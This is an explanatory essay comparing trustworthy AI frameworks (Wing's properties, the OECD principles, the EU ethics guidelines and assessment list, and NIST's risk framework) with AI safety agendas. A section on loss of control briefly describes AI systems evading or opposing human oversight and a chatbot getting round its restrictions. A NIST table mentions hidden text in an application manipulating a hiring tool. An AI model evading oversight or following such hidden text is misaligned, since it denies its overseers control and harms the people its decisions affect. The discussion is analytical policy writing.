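# Trustworthy AI frameworks: how they combine fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability, and how they compare with AI safety agendas

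## What trustworthy AI means and where the idea came from

Trustworthy AI is the name that governments, standards bodies and companies give to artificial intelligence that has the properties on a published list. The lists differ in length and wording, but most include fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability, transparency and accountability. The best known are the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the 2023 risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three are voluntary, though the European guidelines later influenced binding law. Legislators have also drawn on a separate body of work, usually called AI safety, that concentrates on severe harm from highly capable systems.

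### Six properties and a loan application

In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020) reduced each property to a one-line question. Suppose, for example, that a bank trains a model on its past loans and uses it to approve or refuse new applicants. *Fairness* means that the outcomes are unbiased. On the simplest reading, two applicants with the same finances get the same answer whatever their sex or ethnic origin, though researchers have several definitions, some of them incompatible. *Robustness* concerns how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the input. A misspelt street name should not turn an approval into a refusal, and a trick for gaming the form should not turn a refusal into an approval. *Privacy* means that the system protects people's identity and data, so that nobody can recover a past customer's salary by querying the model.

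*Transparency* and *explainability* are easy to confuse. A loan model is transparent if an outsider can see how it produces its outcomes, for instance from published documents on its data, design and known weaknesses. It is explainable if the bank can give a refused applicant a reason they can understand, such as having too much debt for their income. A bank could publish everything about a complicated model and still be unable to explain a particular refusal. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person or organization answers for the outcome, so the applicant has somewhere to complain and the bank cannot blame the software.

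### The older list from computing

Wing traced these properties to earlier work on telephone networks and the internet. In *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), the US National Research Council's Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness called a networked system trustworthy if it does what people require of it despite disruption, human error and hostile attack, and "does not do other things". The committee had computer networks in mind, but read literally, the last clause would also cover an AI system that pursued goals its operators never set.

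The committee also made two points that still hold. A system can be untrustworthy even if all its components are trustworthy, and markets supply some properties better than others. Vendors compete on reliability because buyers can easily judge it, but few buyers paid for security, which is hard to measure.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took up the subject in 2001 with a research program. In its announcement, *Trusted Computing (TC)*, the agency treated security, privacy, safety and reliability as aspects of trustworthiness and warned that the means of achieving one interact with the others. The program was small, with $4 million to $6 million for the 2002 fiscal year spread over 20 to 25 awards. Successor programs followed in 2004, 2007 and 2011. The 2004 call, *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation*, already extended the subject to a system's social, legal, organizational and economic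 setting, the focus of much of the later debate about AI.

Microsoft also adopted the word "trustworthy", after two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit its products in 2001 and led some customers to reconsider using them. Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the executive Craig Mundie then proposed focusing on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Bill Gates announced the initiative to all staff in January 2002, asking for products "as available, reliable and secure as standard services such as electricity". A year later, Microsoft (2003) was calling the fourth pillar "business integrity". Unlike the other three, it concerns the company's conduct rather than its software, and it looks like the closest predecessor of accountability in today's lists.

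According to Wing, two decades of this work had produced agreement on six properties: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she added accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and the ethical collection and use of data, and left room for "others, yet to be identified". *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2025), the notes from a lecture she gave five years later, contains nearly the same list.

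Wing's paper is mostly about proof, and it shows why moving from trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI took more than adding properties to the list. Engineers who verify ordinary software write M ⊨ P, meaning that the program M satisfies the property P. They often add a description E of the program's environment and write E, M ⊨ P. A successful proof covers every input, and a failed attempt can produce a counterexample that helps locate the fault. For a machine-learned model, Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for both the data the developers have and the data the model will receive after release.

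In the bank's case, M is the loan model, P might be some measure of equal treatment, and D has to include next year's applicants. Nobody has data on those applicants yet, so the bank must make assumptions about them. Wing pointed out that these may well be the same assumptions used to build the model, which would make the check circular. Requiring P to hold for every conceivable population doesn't solve the problem, because the model is only meant for populations that could really occur. Wing suggested testing the description of D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step. Some properties, including transparency and ethics, may be impossible to define formally. Even if the bank can prove that its model is fair, the proof applies only to a stated population, and the bank has to check again when its customers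 change.

### How the lists converged in 2018 and 2019

While computer scientists were extending their list, companies, ministries and campaign groups were writing others. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review from ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to collect all these ethics guidelines. They screened four web pages that linked to such documents, ran Google searches for phrases like "AI principles" and "ethical AI", followed up references, and kept looking for new documents until 23 April 2019. They found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while none came from African or South American countries. One researcher then tagged the text, and two researchers grouped the tags into eleven principles.

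No principle appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
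| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

This convergence is real but shallow, because the count only records mentions. A document that recommends companies publish their source code counts the same for transparency as one that recommends they only disclose that they use AI. Jobin and colleagues found wide disagreement about what the principles mean, who has to act on them and which should take priority when they conflict. They also noted that their search probably favoured texts in English.

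The grouping also obscures safety by putting it in the same row as every other kind of harm, and the harms the documents referred to were mostly discrimination, loss of privacy and bodily injury. The researchers do not list the term "robustness" under any of the eleven principles. Since it is prominent in Wing's list and in the official frameworks, it probably came into policy from computing, and the frameworks are best understood as a merger of an engineering list with an ethical one.

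The OECD's principles are a clear case of that merger. In May 2018 the organization's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the result, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 22 May. The European guidelines had come out shortly before, from an expert group of similar size. The Recommendation has five principles:

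- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, for human rights and for democracy, a heading that also takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from this text. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that have now made this commitment, including the European Union.

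The OECD has also changed the text since 2019. In November 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate content. A larger revision in May 2024 added calls for safeguards against intentional misuse and for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour".

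### Trustworthy, responsible and ethical

*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's response to a technology or to the way its makers developed it. A technology is trustworthy if it has properties that justify that trust. Customers may trust a biased loan model or distrust a sound one. Only 28 of the 84 documents in the Zurich count mention trust as a principle, and a few include a warning that more public trust could mean less scrutiny of the companies that build AI.

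Writers use the adjectives "trustworthy" and "responsible" much more loosely. The OECD uses both in its heading "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". Wing (2021) introduced the computing-journal version of *Trustworthy AI* with a line about "the pursuit of responsible AI". In *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025) list six principles of responsible AI that could equally describe trustworthy AI, namely transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. They add that trustworthy AI has no generally accepted definition.

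Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) try to distinguish trustworthy AI from ethical AI and responsible AI in *Trustworthy AI*, a survey of technical methods. They connect ethical AI with five moral principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. In their account, responsible AI also places duties on the people who use and govern the technology, whereas trustworthy AI is mainly about the technology itself. Their definition of trustworthy AI requires benefits "with no threat or risk of harm". No loan model could meet that standard, since any lender will sometimes refuse a good customer. A list of properties is easier to work with, because a developer can meet each one to a degree.

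The boundary between technology and people is also less clear than Liu and colleagues suggest, since every major list includes accountability, and only people and organizations can be accountable. Still, the distinction roughly matches how people use the terms. "Ethical" usually refers to the values at stake and "trustworthy" to the properties a system should have. "Responsible" describes an organization's conduct, so a company's internal rules, reviews and tools for applying such a list are usually called a responsible AI program.

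### AI safety, loss of control and catastrophic misuse

An AI safety agenda is a research or policy program aimed mainly at preventing severe harm from highly capable AI.

*Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it more strictly as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need capabilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a tendency to use them in ways that lead to loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

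They do not fully agree on what "loss of control" means either. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it already covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions. The definition affects any comparison with trustworthy AI. Almost every clause on robustness or human oversight deals with loss of control under the loose reading, while the strict one requires a framework to address the case in which people try to regain control of a system and fail.

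*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control, following the international report. In the active form, systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the system's judgement. A bank whose staff stopped reading the model's refusals would be a very small example. The passive form poses a problem for the trustworthy AI project, because a system that does well on every listed property gives people more reason to stop checking it.

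*Catastrophic misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It is the most severe form of malicious use. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* describes the international report's category of malicious use, which ranges from ordinary crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Tricking the bank's model into granting a fraudulent loan is therefore misuse, but not catastrophic misuse.

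Readers cannot tell the two traditions apart by their vocabulary. The 84 documents in the Zurich count include OpenAI's charter, the Future of Life Institute's principles and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, all of which safety researchers would claim as their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has "trustworthy" in its subtitle and a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. A comparison therefore has to be based on what the texts require. The two main questions are whether loss of control and catastrophic misuse appear in the trustworthy AI frameworks, by name or in substance, and which tradition shaped the laws that governments went on to pass.

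## How the European expert group built its seven requirements

The European guidelines of April 2019 go further than most lists from that time because they work down from abstract rights to questions that a developer can answer about a particular system. The European Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write these ethics guidelines and then to recommend policy and investment.

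The group had 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to slides that one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, prepared for a European Parliament panel (*AI at the service of society*, 2019). The companies included Google, IBM, Nokia, Airbus and SAP. A consumer organization, a trade union confederation and the digital rights group Access Now also had seats, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extreme risks from AI.

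The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and held a public consultation until 1 February 2019. The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version was due on 20 March and appeared on 8 April.

### From rights to principles

The construction starts from the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) picks out five families of rights that matter most for AI:

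- human dignity
- individual freedom
- democracy, justice and the rule of law
- equality and non-discrimination
- citizens' rights, such as access to public documents

The group argued that Europe has decades of agreed practice in applying these rights, so companies would face less uncertainty than with a new set of values.

Ethical principles come next, and the draft illustrates this step with human dignity. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. They need enough information to choose freely, so a developer should seek their informed consent.

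The draft had five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair and operate transparently. The final text has four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which covers both openness about a system and explanations of its decisions. The group dropped "do good", which seems sensible for a list of obligations. The draft's wording suggested that a system should promote a fair and peaceful society. The developer of a song recommender would struggle to show that it does this, but can show that it harms nobody.

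The draft's five principles follow less closely from European fundamental rights than they appear to. Four come from a textbook of medical ethics. The AI4People project had already applied those four to AI and added a fifth, explicability, and four of its paper's thirteen authors sat in the expert group. The principles therefore existed before the group connected them to European rights. The group partly acknowledged this in the draft, writing that "values may often precede fundamental rights". This doesn't make the principles wrong, but another team starting from the same Charter could reasonably have arrived at different ones.

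### Lawful, ethical and robust

The draft said trustworthy AI should have an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and be technically robust, since a well-meant system can still cause harm if its makers lack technical skill. The final guidelines separate law from ethics, so AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They also widen robustness to include the social setting in which people use the system.

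The guidelines name lawfulness as a component but give advice only on the other two. The group assumed that developers already obey the law. Rules on data protection, discrimination and product safety applied to AI in 2019 regardless of the voluntary guidelines, and the group did not want anyone to read its text as legal advice. It left the question of whether Europe needed new laws to its second task. The bank from the earlier example therefore could not use the guidelines to find out whether its loan model was legal.

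### Ten requirements become seven

Principles such as fairness are too general to build from, so the second chapter turns them into requirements. The draft had ten requirements and the final text has seven, mostly because the group merged some of them.

| Final requirement | Draft requirements merged into it | What it asks of a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy | Let users make informed choices, do not manipulate them, and make sure people can supervise and override the system |
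| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Protect the system from attack, prepare a fallback plan, and check that results are accurate and reproducible |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Protect personal data throughout the system's life, check data quality and control access |
| Transparency | Transparency | Keep records of data and decisions, explain decisions, and tell people that they are dealing with AI |
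| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Look for and reduce unfair bias, make the system accessible, and consult the people it affects |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Consider energy use and the effects on work, social life and democracy |
| Accountability | Accountability | Allow audits, report harm, document trade-offs and offer redress |

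Well-being is the only new heading, but the draft had already mentioned the environment under "do no harm" and social benefits under "do good". The group therefore restored as a requirement some of what it had removed from the principles. It also moved safety, which had its own heading in the draft, under robustness. The draft had defined safety as a system doing what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment, which is close to the ordinary idea of product safety.

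Both the draft and the final guidelines treat all the requirements as equally important, so they give developers a procedure for handling conflicts between them: identify the conflict, weigh the options and document the choice. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, noted that the final text says more than the draft about such conflicts and about existing law.

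The final version, in April, lacked two things the group had promised in the draft. One was a mechanism for organizations to endorse the guidelines formally. The other was a set of tailored questions for four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The final version instead has one general list of questions, which the Commission then asked organizations to try out. The lack of tailored questions probably matters more, because the group itself insisted that any such list must fit the particular system and setting.

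### One requirement, down to its questions

Non-discrimination appears at every stage of the framework. The Charter prohibits discrimination, the principle of fairness restates this for AI, and the fifth requirement is that developers avoid unfair bias. The assessment list then breaks that requirement into questions.

In the draft, the questions on non-discrimination mainly required developers to say what causes decisions to vary under the same conditions, whether they have a strategy against bias in data and algorithms, whether they keep testing for bias once the system is in use, and to whom people can complain. Oddly, the questions about how to define and measure fairness came under "design for all", next to those about access for people with disabilities. Merging the two headings brought the questions on fairness and non-discrimination together.

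The wording also changed. In the draft, the question about each measure of fairness was "how is it measured and assured?" In the pilot list of April 2019, the matching question is whether the developer used a quantitative analysis or metrics to test its definition of fairness, which can be answered with a yes instead of a description.

The group published a revised list in July 2020 under the name Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ALTAI. It kept the central question about a strategy against bias and added two more, one on teaching designers and developers about the bias they may introduce and one on consulting affected communities about the right definition of fairness. Organizations should now assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before starting on the list.

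Suppose the bank defines fairness as equal approval rates for men and women, checks the rates every month, trains its staff and publishes an address for complaints. It can truthfully answer yes to most of the questions on bias. A reader can learn from those answers that the bank chose a definition, collected figures and has somewhere to send complaints, but not whether equal approval rates are the right definition for lending or what the figures were. A bank that approved 60% of men and 59% of women could give the same answer as one that approved 60% of men and 40% of women, because the question about metrics sets no limit on the gap.

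The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* presents the list as a tool for self-evaluation, so nobody outside an organization has to check its answers. The list's intended users include developers, data scientists, legal officers, managers and procurement staff, according to *European Commission's High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List*. The list is voluntary, and organizations may add or ignore questions. When it came out, no certification scheme let a company show others that it had followed the list, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

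The group had warned in its draft that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes", yet the European Commission describes the 2020 list as an "accessible and dynamic checklist". Its usefulness depends largely on who fills it in. A bank is more likely to discover a problem if its lawyers, data scientists and branch staff argue over each answer than if one junior employee completes the form the day before launch.

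### What the pilot tested

The 2020 revision drew on a trial that began in June 2019. More than 450 organizations and individuals had registered with a few days left to sign up, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Is your AI trustworthy?*. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* reports that over 350 took part, so a fair number of those who signed up probably never gave feedback.

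The feedback came in three forms. Some participants filled in one of two questionnaires, for technical or non-technical respondents. Others shared good practice through the Commission's online forum, and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, as DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* reports. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the organizations selected for interviews had first expressed an interest.

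This is a reasonable way to find out whether questions are clear and relevant, but it cannot show whether the list makes systems better. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar systems built with and without the list, or at least have two teams assess the same system separately and see whether their answers agree. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that organizations still struggle to turn the principles into daily practice, particularly in regulated fields such as health care and law.

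### The "ethics washing" dispute

Metzinger became the guidelines' best-known critic from inside the group. In his slides, he defines "ethics washing" as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policymaking and regulation. He thought the guidelines risked serving this purpose and blamed the influence of industry.

The journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members for *No red lines*. They counted 23 members from companies and, with representatives of lobbying associations included, 26 from industry. That was half the group, while only four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organization BEUC, complained to the journalists that the group had no academic expert on data protection. Another press investigation, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, reports that the Commission refused to release the members'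 declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, which had criticized the weight of industry in the group, itself takes money from technology companies.

The dispute over "red lines" is better evidence that companies shaped the text than a headcount, which shows only that they had the opportunity. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, from the online retailer Zalando, had the job of listing things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pushed to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document. Pachl attributed the removal of "red lines" to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope,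 who declined to comment. Bergmann worked for a company too, so the dispute was not simply between business and academia.

The published texts partly support Metzinger's account. The December draft includes all four subjects, but under the heading "critical concerns" and with a note that the members could not agree on them. It does not use the phrase "red lines", so Metzinger had probably lost that argument before the public consultation began. The group softened other wording later. The draft said that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but the matching passage in the final text has no such sentence. The group also moved the critical concerns to a set of examples near the end and shortened a passage on longer-term risks.

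However, the final April guidelines keep some firm limits. They describe certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and state that a developer who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. Developers must still decide when they have reached that point, whereas a ban on citizen scoring would have given them a specific limit.

In an April 2019 newspaper article, reprinted in part in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. Häggström (2019) shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He and Metzinger had worked together on passages that the group did not use. Klöver and Fanta found the practical advice "remarkably concrete"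 compared with earlier voluntary codes. Metzinger wanted to move the debate to universities, and Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* reports his proposal that the EU spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics.

Metzinger also accused the Commission of using ethics to make an investment strategy look better. The Commission clearly had a commercial motive. The draft refers to developing "a unique brand of AI", and the German study *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* describes trustworthy AI as an attempt to create a selling point against American and Chinese competitors. But a company can have commercial reasons for making a safer product, and Metzinger did not reject the strategy altogether. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European idea exactly right and explained how ethical technology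 might help Europe compete where it had already fallen behind.

The group could answer the charge of ethics washing by pointing to its draft, which says that the guidelines should neither replace nor discourage regulation. The EU did later pass a binding law that refers to the seven requirements, which mostly supports that answer. The guidelines may still have caused some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on schedule. By 2020 the complaint had changed. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, were criticizing the Commission for ignoring its own experts in its plans for regulation.

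### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the name. In the newspaper article, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This objection draws on a distinction many philosophers make between trust and reliance. People rely on a shelf to hold their books and are annoyed if it collapses. If a friend breaks a promise, they feel betrayed, because the friend knew they were depending on it and could have acted differently. On this view, people can rely on a loan model as they do on a shelf, but it is a mistake to talk of trusting it.

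One reply is that the group meant trust in more than the machine. The draft says that trust in AI includes trust in the technology, in the laws and norms that govern it, and in the companies and public bodies behind it. The final text likewise extends trustworthiness to all the people and processes around a system. When a customer trusts a bank's loan model, much of that trust is in the bank and its regulator.

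Another reply is that engineers used to talk of trustworthy networks, and nobody took them to mean that a network has motives. Some philosophers also define trust more broadly. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope. Under that definition the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes sense, but trust also sounds less desirable, since a bank that stops questioning its loan model will be slower to notice when the model goes wrong.

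These replies seem to me to answer the complaint about language, but Metzinger had a practical point that does not depend on it.

He argued that good, robust AI helps an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Accuracy, security and reliability help whoever runs the system, including a police force that uses it to track dissidents. The questions about fundamental rights, society and democracy do address a system's purpose, but the self-assessment is voluntary, and the police force would answer them itself.

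## How NIST defines and organizes its seven characteristics

NIST's list starts from engineering vocabulary instead of rights, and it comes with a procedure for managing risk. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after a process that its page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes as open and consensus-driven. NIST consulted the public instead of appointing a panel like the 52 European experts. It issued a public request for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *Executive Summary* (2023).

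The first part of the framework defines seven properties of trustworthy AI, which NIST calls "characteristics". The second part, the Core, sets out four functions that an organization can use to work on them.

### Seven characteristics, some with borrowed definitions

Suppose a retailer uses software that reads applications for warehouse jobs and scores each applicant. The table applies the definitions in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's third chapter, to that software.

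| Characteristic | Meaning | Source of the definition | For the hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of a specific use, and it keeps working for a given time under given conditions | ISO standards | High scorers do turn out to be better warehouse workers, this year and next |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | ISO standard | Hardly applies |
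| Secure and resilient | The system resists attack and unauthorized access, and copes with unexpected events | Resilience adapted from an ISO standard | Hidden text in an application cannot raise the score |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | NIST | Applicants can find out that software scored them |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context | NIST | A recruiter can see why an applicant scored badly |
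| Privacy-enhanced | The system respects norms that protect autonomy, identity and dignity | NIST's own privacy framework | The tool does not infer an illness from a gap in employment |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers and users deal with harmful bias and discrimination | NIST | Women and men with the same record get similar scores |

Most of the borrowed wording comes from a technical specification on trustworthiness vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2022. NIST borrows wording only for the engineering characteristics. It wrote its own text for transparency, explainability and fairness, and warns that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and can shift with the application. It never defines accountability, stating only that it presupposes transparency.

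The ISO definitions each depend on conditions that somebody has to specify: a "specific intended use" for validity, "given conditions" for reliability and "defined conditions" for safety. Evidence that the tool works for warehouse jobs does not show that it works for choosing store managers. The definition of safety also covers only danger to life, health, property or the environment. An applicant who loses a job to a faulty score has suffered real harm, but not of these kinds, so the retailer would have to deal with it under validity or fairness.

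NIST puts accuracy and robustness, which many lists treat separately, under "valid and reliable." It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including uses that nobody planned for. If the retailer did start scoring managers with the warehouse tool, a robust system would at least fail in a way that limits the harm. NIST acknowledges that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

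NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, which many writers conflate. Transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. A rejected job applicant might learn that the hiring tool gave her 41 points out of 100 (what), that it compares applications with those of past employees (how), and that her score was low because she had never worked night shifts (why). She would probably care most about the why, while a company auditing the tool would need all three.

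The passage on fairness has the most detail about causes. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias is present in institutions and society, computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and human-cognitive bias affects how people read a system's output. The retailer could have all three. Its industry may have hired few women for decades, the training data may include few applicants over 50, and a busy recruiter may treat a score of 70 as a pass mark although nobody set one. None of this requires intent to discriminate. NIST adds that reducing bias does not by itself make a system fair. For example, a tool with balanced scores is still unfair to a blind applicant who cannot complete the online form.

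### Validity as the base, transparency across the rest

In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. If a hiring tool's scores do not predict who will do the job well, it hardly matters that they are confidential and clearly explained. Five characteristics stand side by side on this base. The seventh, "accountable and transparent", is a vertical box beside the other six because it relates to all of them. Outsiders will struggle to find out whether an opaque system is inaccurate or unfair, though a transparent system can still have either fault.

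NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for its other characteristics, whereas the European guidelines rank all seven requirements equally. NIST's structure helps explain cases that a flat list doesn't, such as why a useless system isn't trustworthy even if it scores well on everything else.

The structure is looser than the diagram suggests. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", yet it also writes that all seven rarely apply in every setting and that some matter more than others in a given situation. These statements are consistent only if "weakest" refers to the characteristics that matter for the particular use. NIST also calls validity necessary but accepts that an organization may give up some accuracy to make a system easier to interpret. This implies a minimum level of validity below which no trade is acceptable, but NIST does not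 state one.

### A hiring tool in four functions

NIST divides the Core into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and divides those into categories and then 72 subcategories, most of them worded as outcomes. Govern applies to all of an organization's work on AI risk, while the other three apply to particular systems at particular stages.

The retailer starts governing before anyone has chosen a tool. Senior managers consider employment law, the company's existing policies and how much risk it will accept, then decide who is responsible for hiring software, who may approve it and who may switch it off. They record this in a written policy. The company also lists the new tool in its inventory of AI systems, with the name of the person responsible.

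Mapping establishes the context in which the tool will be used. The head of recruitment, a lawyer and someone from the software vendor write down which jobs the tool is for, who applies for them, where the training data came from and what happens to an applicant with a low score. NIST recommends consulting a broad set of interested parties, which here might include warehouse supervisors and a trade union. The group also has to decide whether the company should use AI for this task at all. It produces a description of the intended use and a list of risks. Suppose one risk on the list is that the vendor trained the tool on hiring decisions at firms that employed few women.

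In the measuring step, testers choose a metric for each risk on that list and run the tool on past applications. They should include people who did not build the tool. NIST asks for realistic test data that represents the expected use, and for the method to be written down. If the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women, although supervisors had rated both groups equally good, the testers record this in a test report, along with any risk they could not find a way to measure.

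In the manage function, the manager responsible then reads the report and decides whether to launch the tool, restrict it, have it fixed or abandon it. Suppose the manager sends the tool back for retraining and lets recruiters use it only as a second opinion in the meantime. The company records the decision and its reasons, the remaining risks, a schedule for checking the shortlisting rates, and instructions for shutting the tool down. If the rates drift apart again, the company repeats the measurements. If it wants to use the tool for store managers, it has to go back to mapping, because the context of use has changed.

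The retailer sends none of these records to NIST, and because the framework is voluntary, it does not have to show them to applicants either. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released a draft in July 2026 with templates for public documentation of AI. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates private standard-setting in the United States. NIST plans to pass the finished text to a standards organization.

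Companies that want more help can use the framework's companion Playbook, which suggests actions, or a profile, which adapts the framework to one technology or sector. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it began another, for critical infrastructure such as power and water, with Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026).

### What the user has to decide

The retailer could follow every step and still launch the tool with shortlisting rates of 30% and 21%, because the seven characteristics set no limit on that gap. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment, so two companies with identical tools and test results can both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions.

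NIST also leaves it to the user to resolve conflicts between characteristics. In one of its examples, techniques that protect privacy reduce accuracy when data is sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. If only 40 of the retailer's past applicants were over 60, blurring their records to protect their privacy could make it impossible to tell whether the tool treats older applicants worse. NIST says analysis can reveal such a conflict and show how large it is, but can't resolve it, because the answer depends on the values involved. The company should resolve it transparently and be able to justify its decision.

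NIST has a good case for not setting numerical thresholds. It wrote for every sector, and an error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender would be intolerable in a tool for reading X-rays. NIST is also not a regulator, and if it published a single number, companies could easily treat it as a target, meet it and stop thinking about it.

When a company says it follows the NIST framework, a customer learns that it has a process, and perhaps that someone wrote the results down, but very little about the product. To learn whether the hiring tool is fair, the customer would need to see the metric, the threshold and the measured gap. The European assessment list has the same weakness, but an outsider can at least ask for the answers to its yes-or-no questions.

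### Comparison with the European list

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write its framework, whereas the European group was only appointed by the Commission. Yet only the European list is based on legal rights. NIST describes its framework as "rights-preserving" but doesn't derive the characteristics from any list of rights, and its passage on fairness refers back to its own research on bias.

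NIST also wrote for a wider audience. It addresses "AI actors", an OECD term for everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including organizations that only operate one, and it intends the framework for organizations of any size in any sector. That suits the retailer, which bought its tool and could not retrain it without the vendor. NIST notes that a designer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently. For example, the vendor may think of validity as accuracy on its test data, while the retailer wants to know how accurate the tool is for its own applicants.

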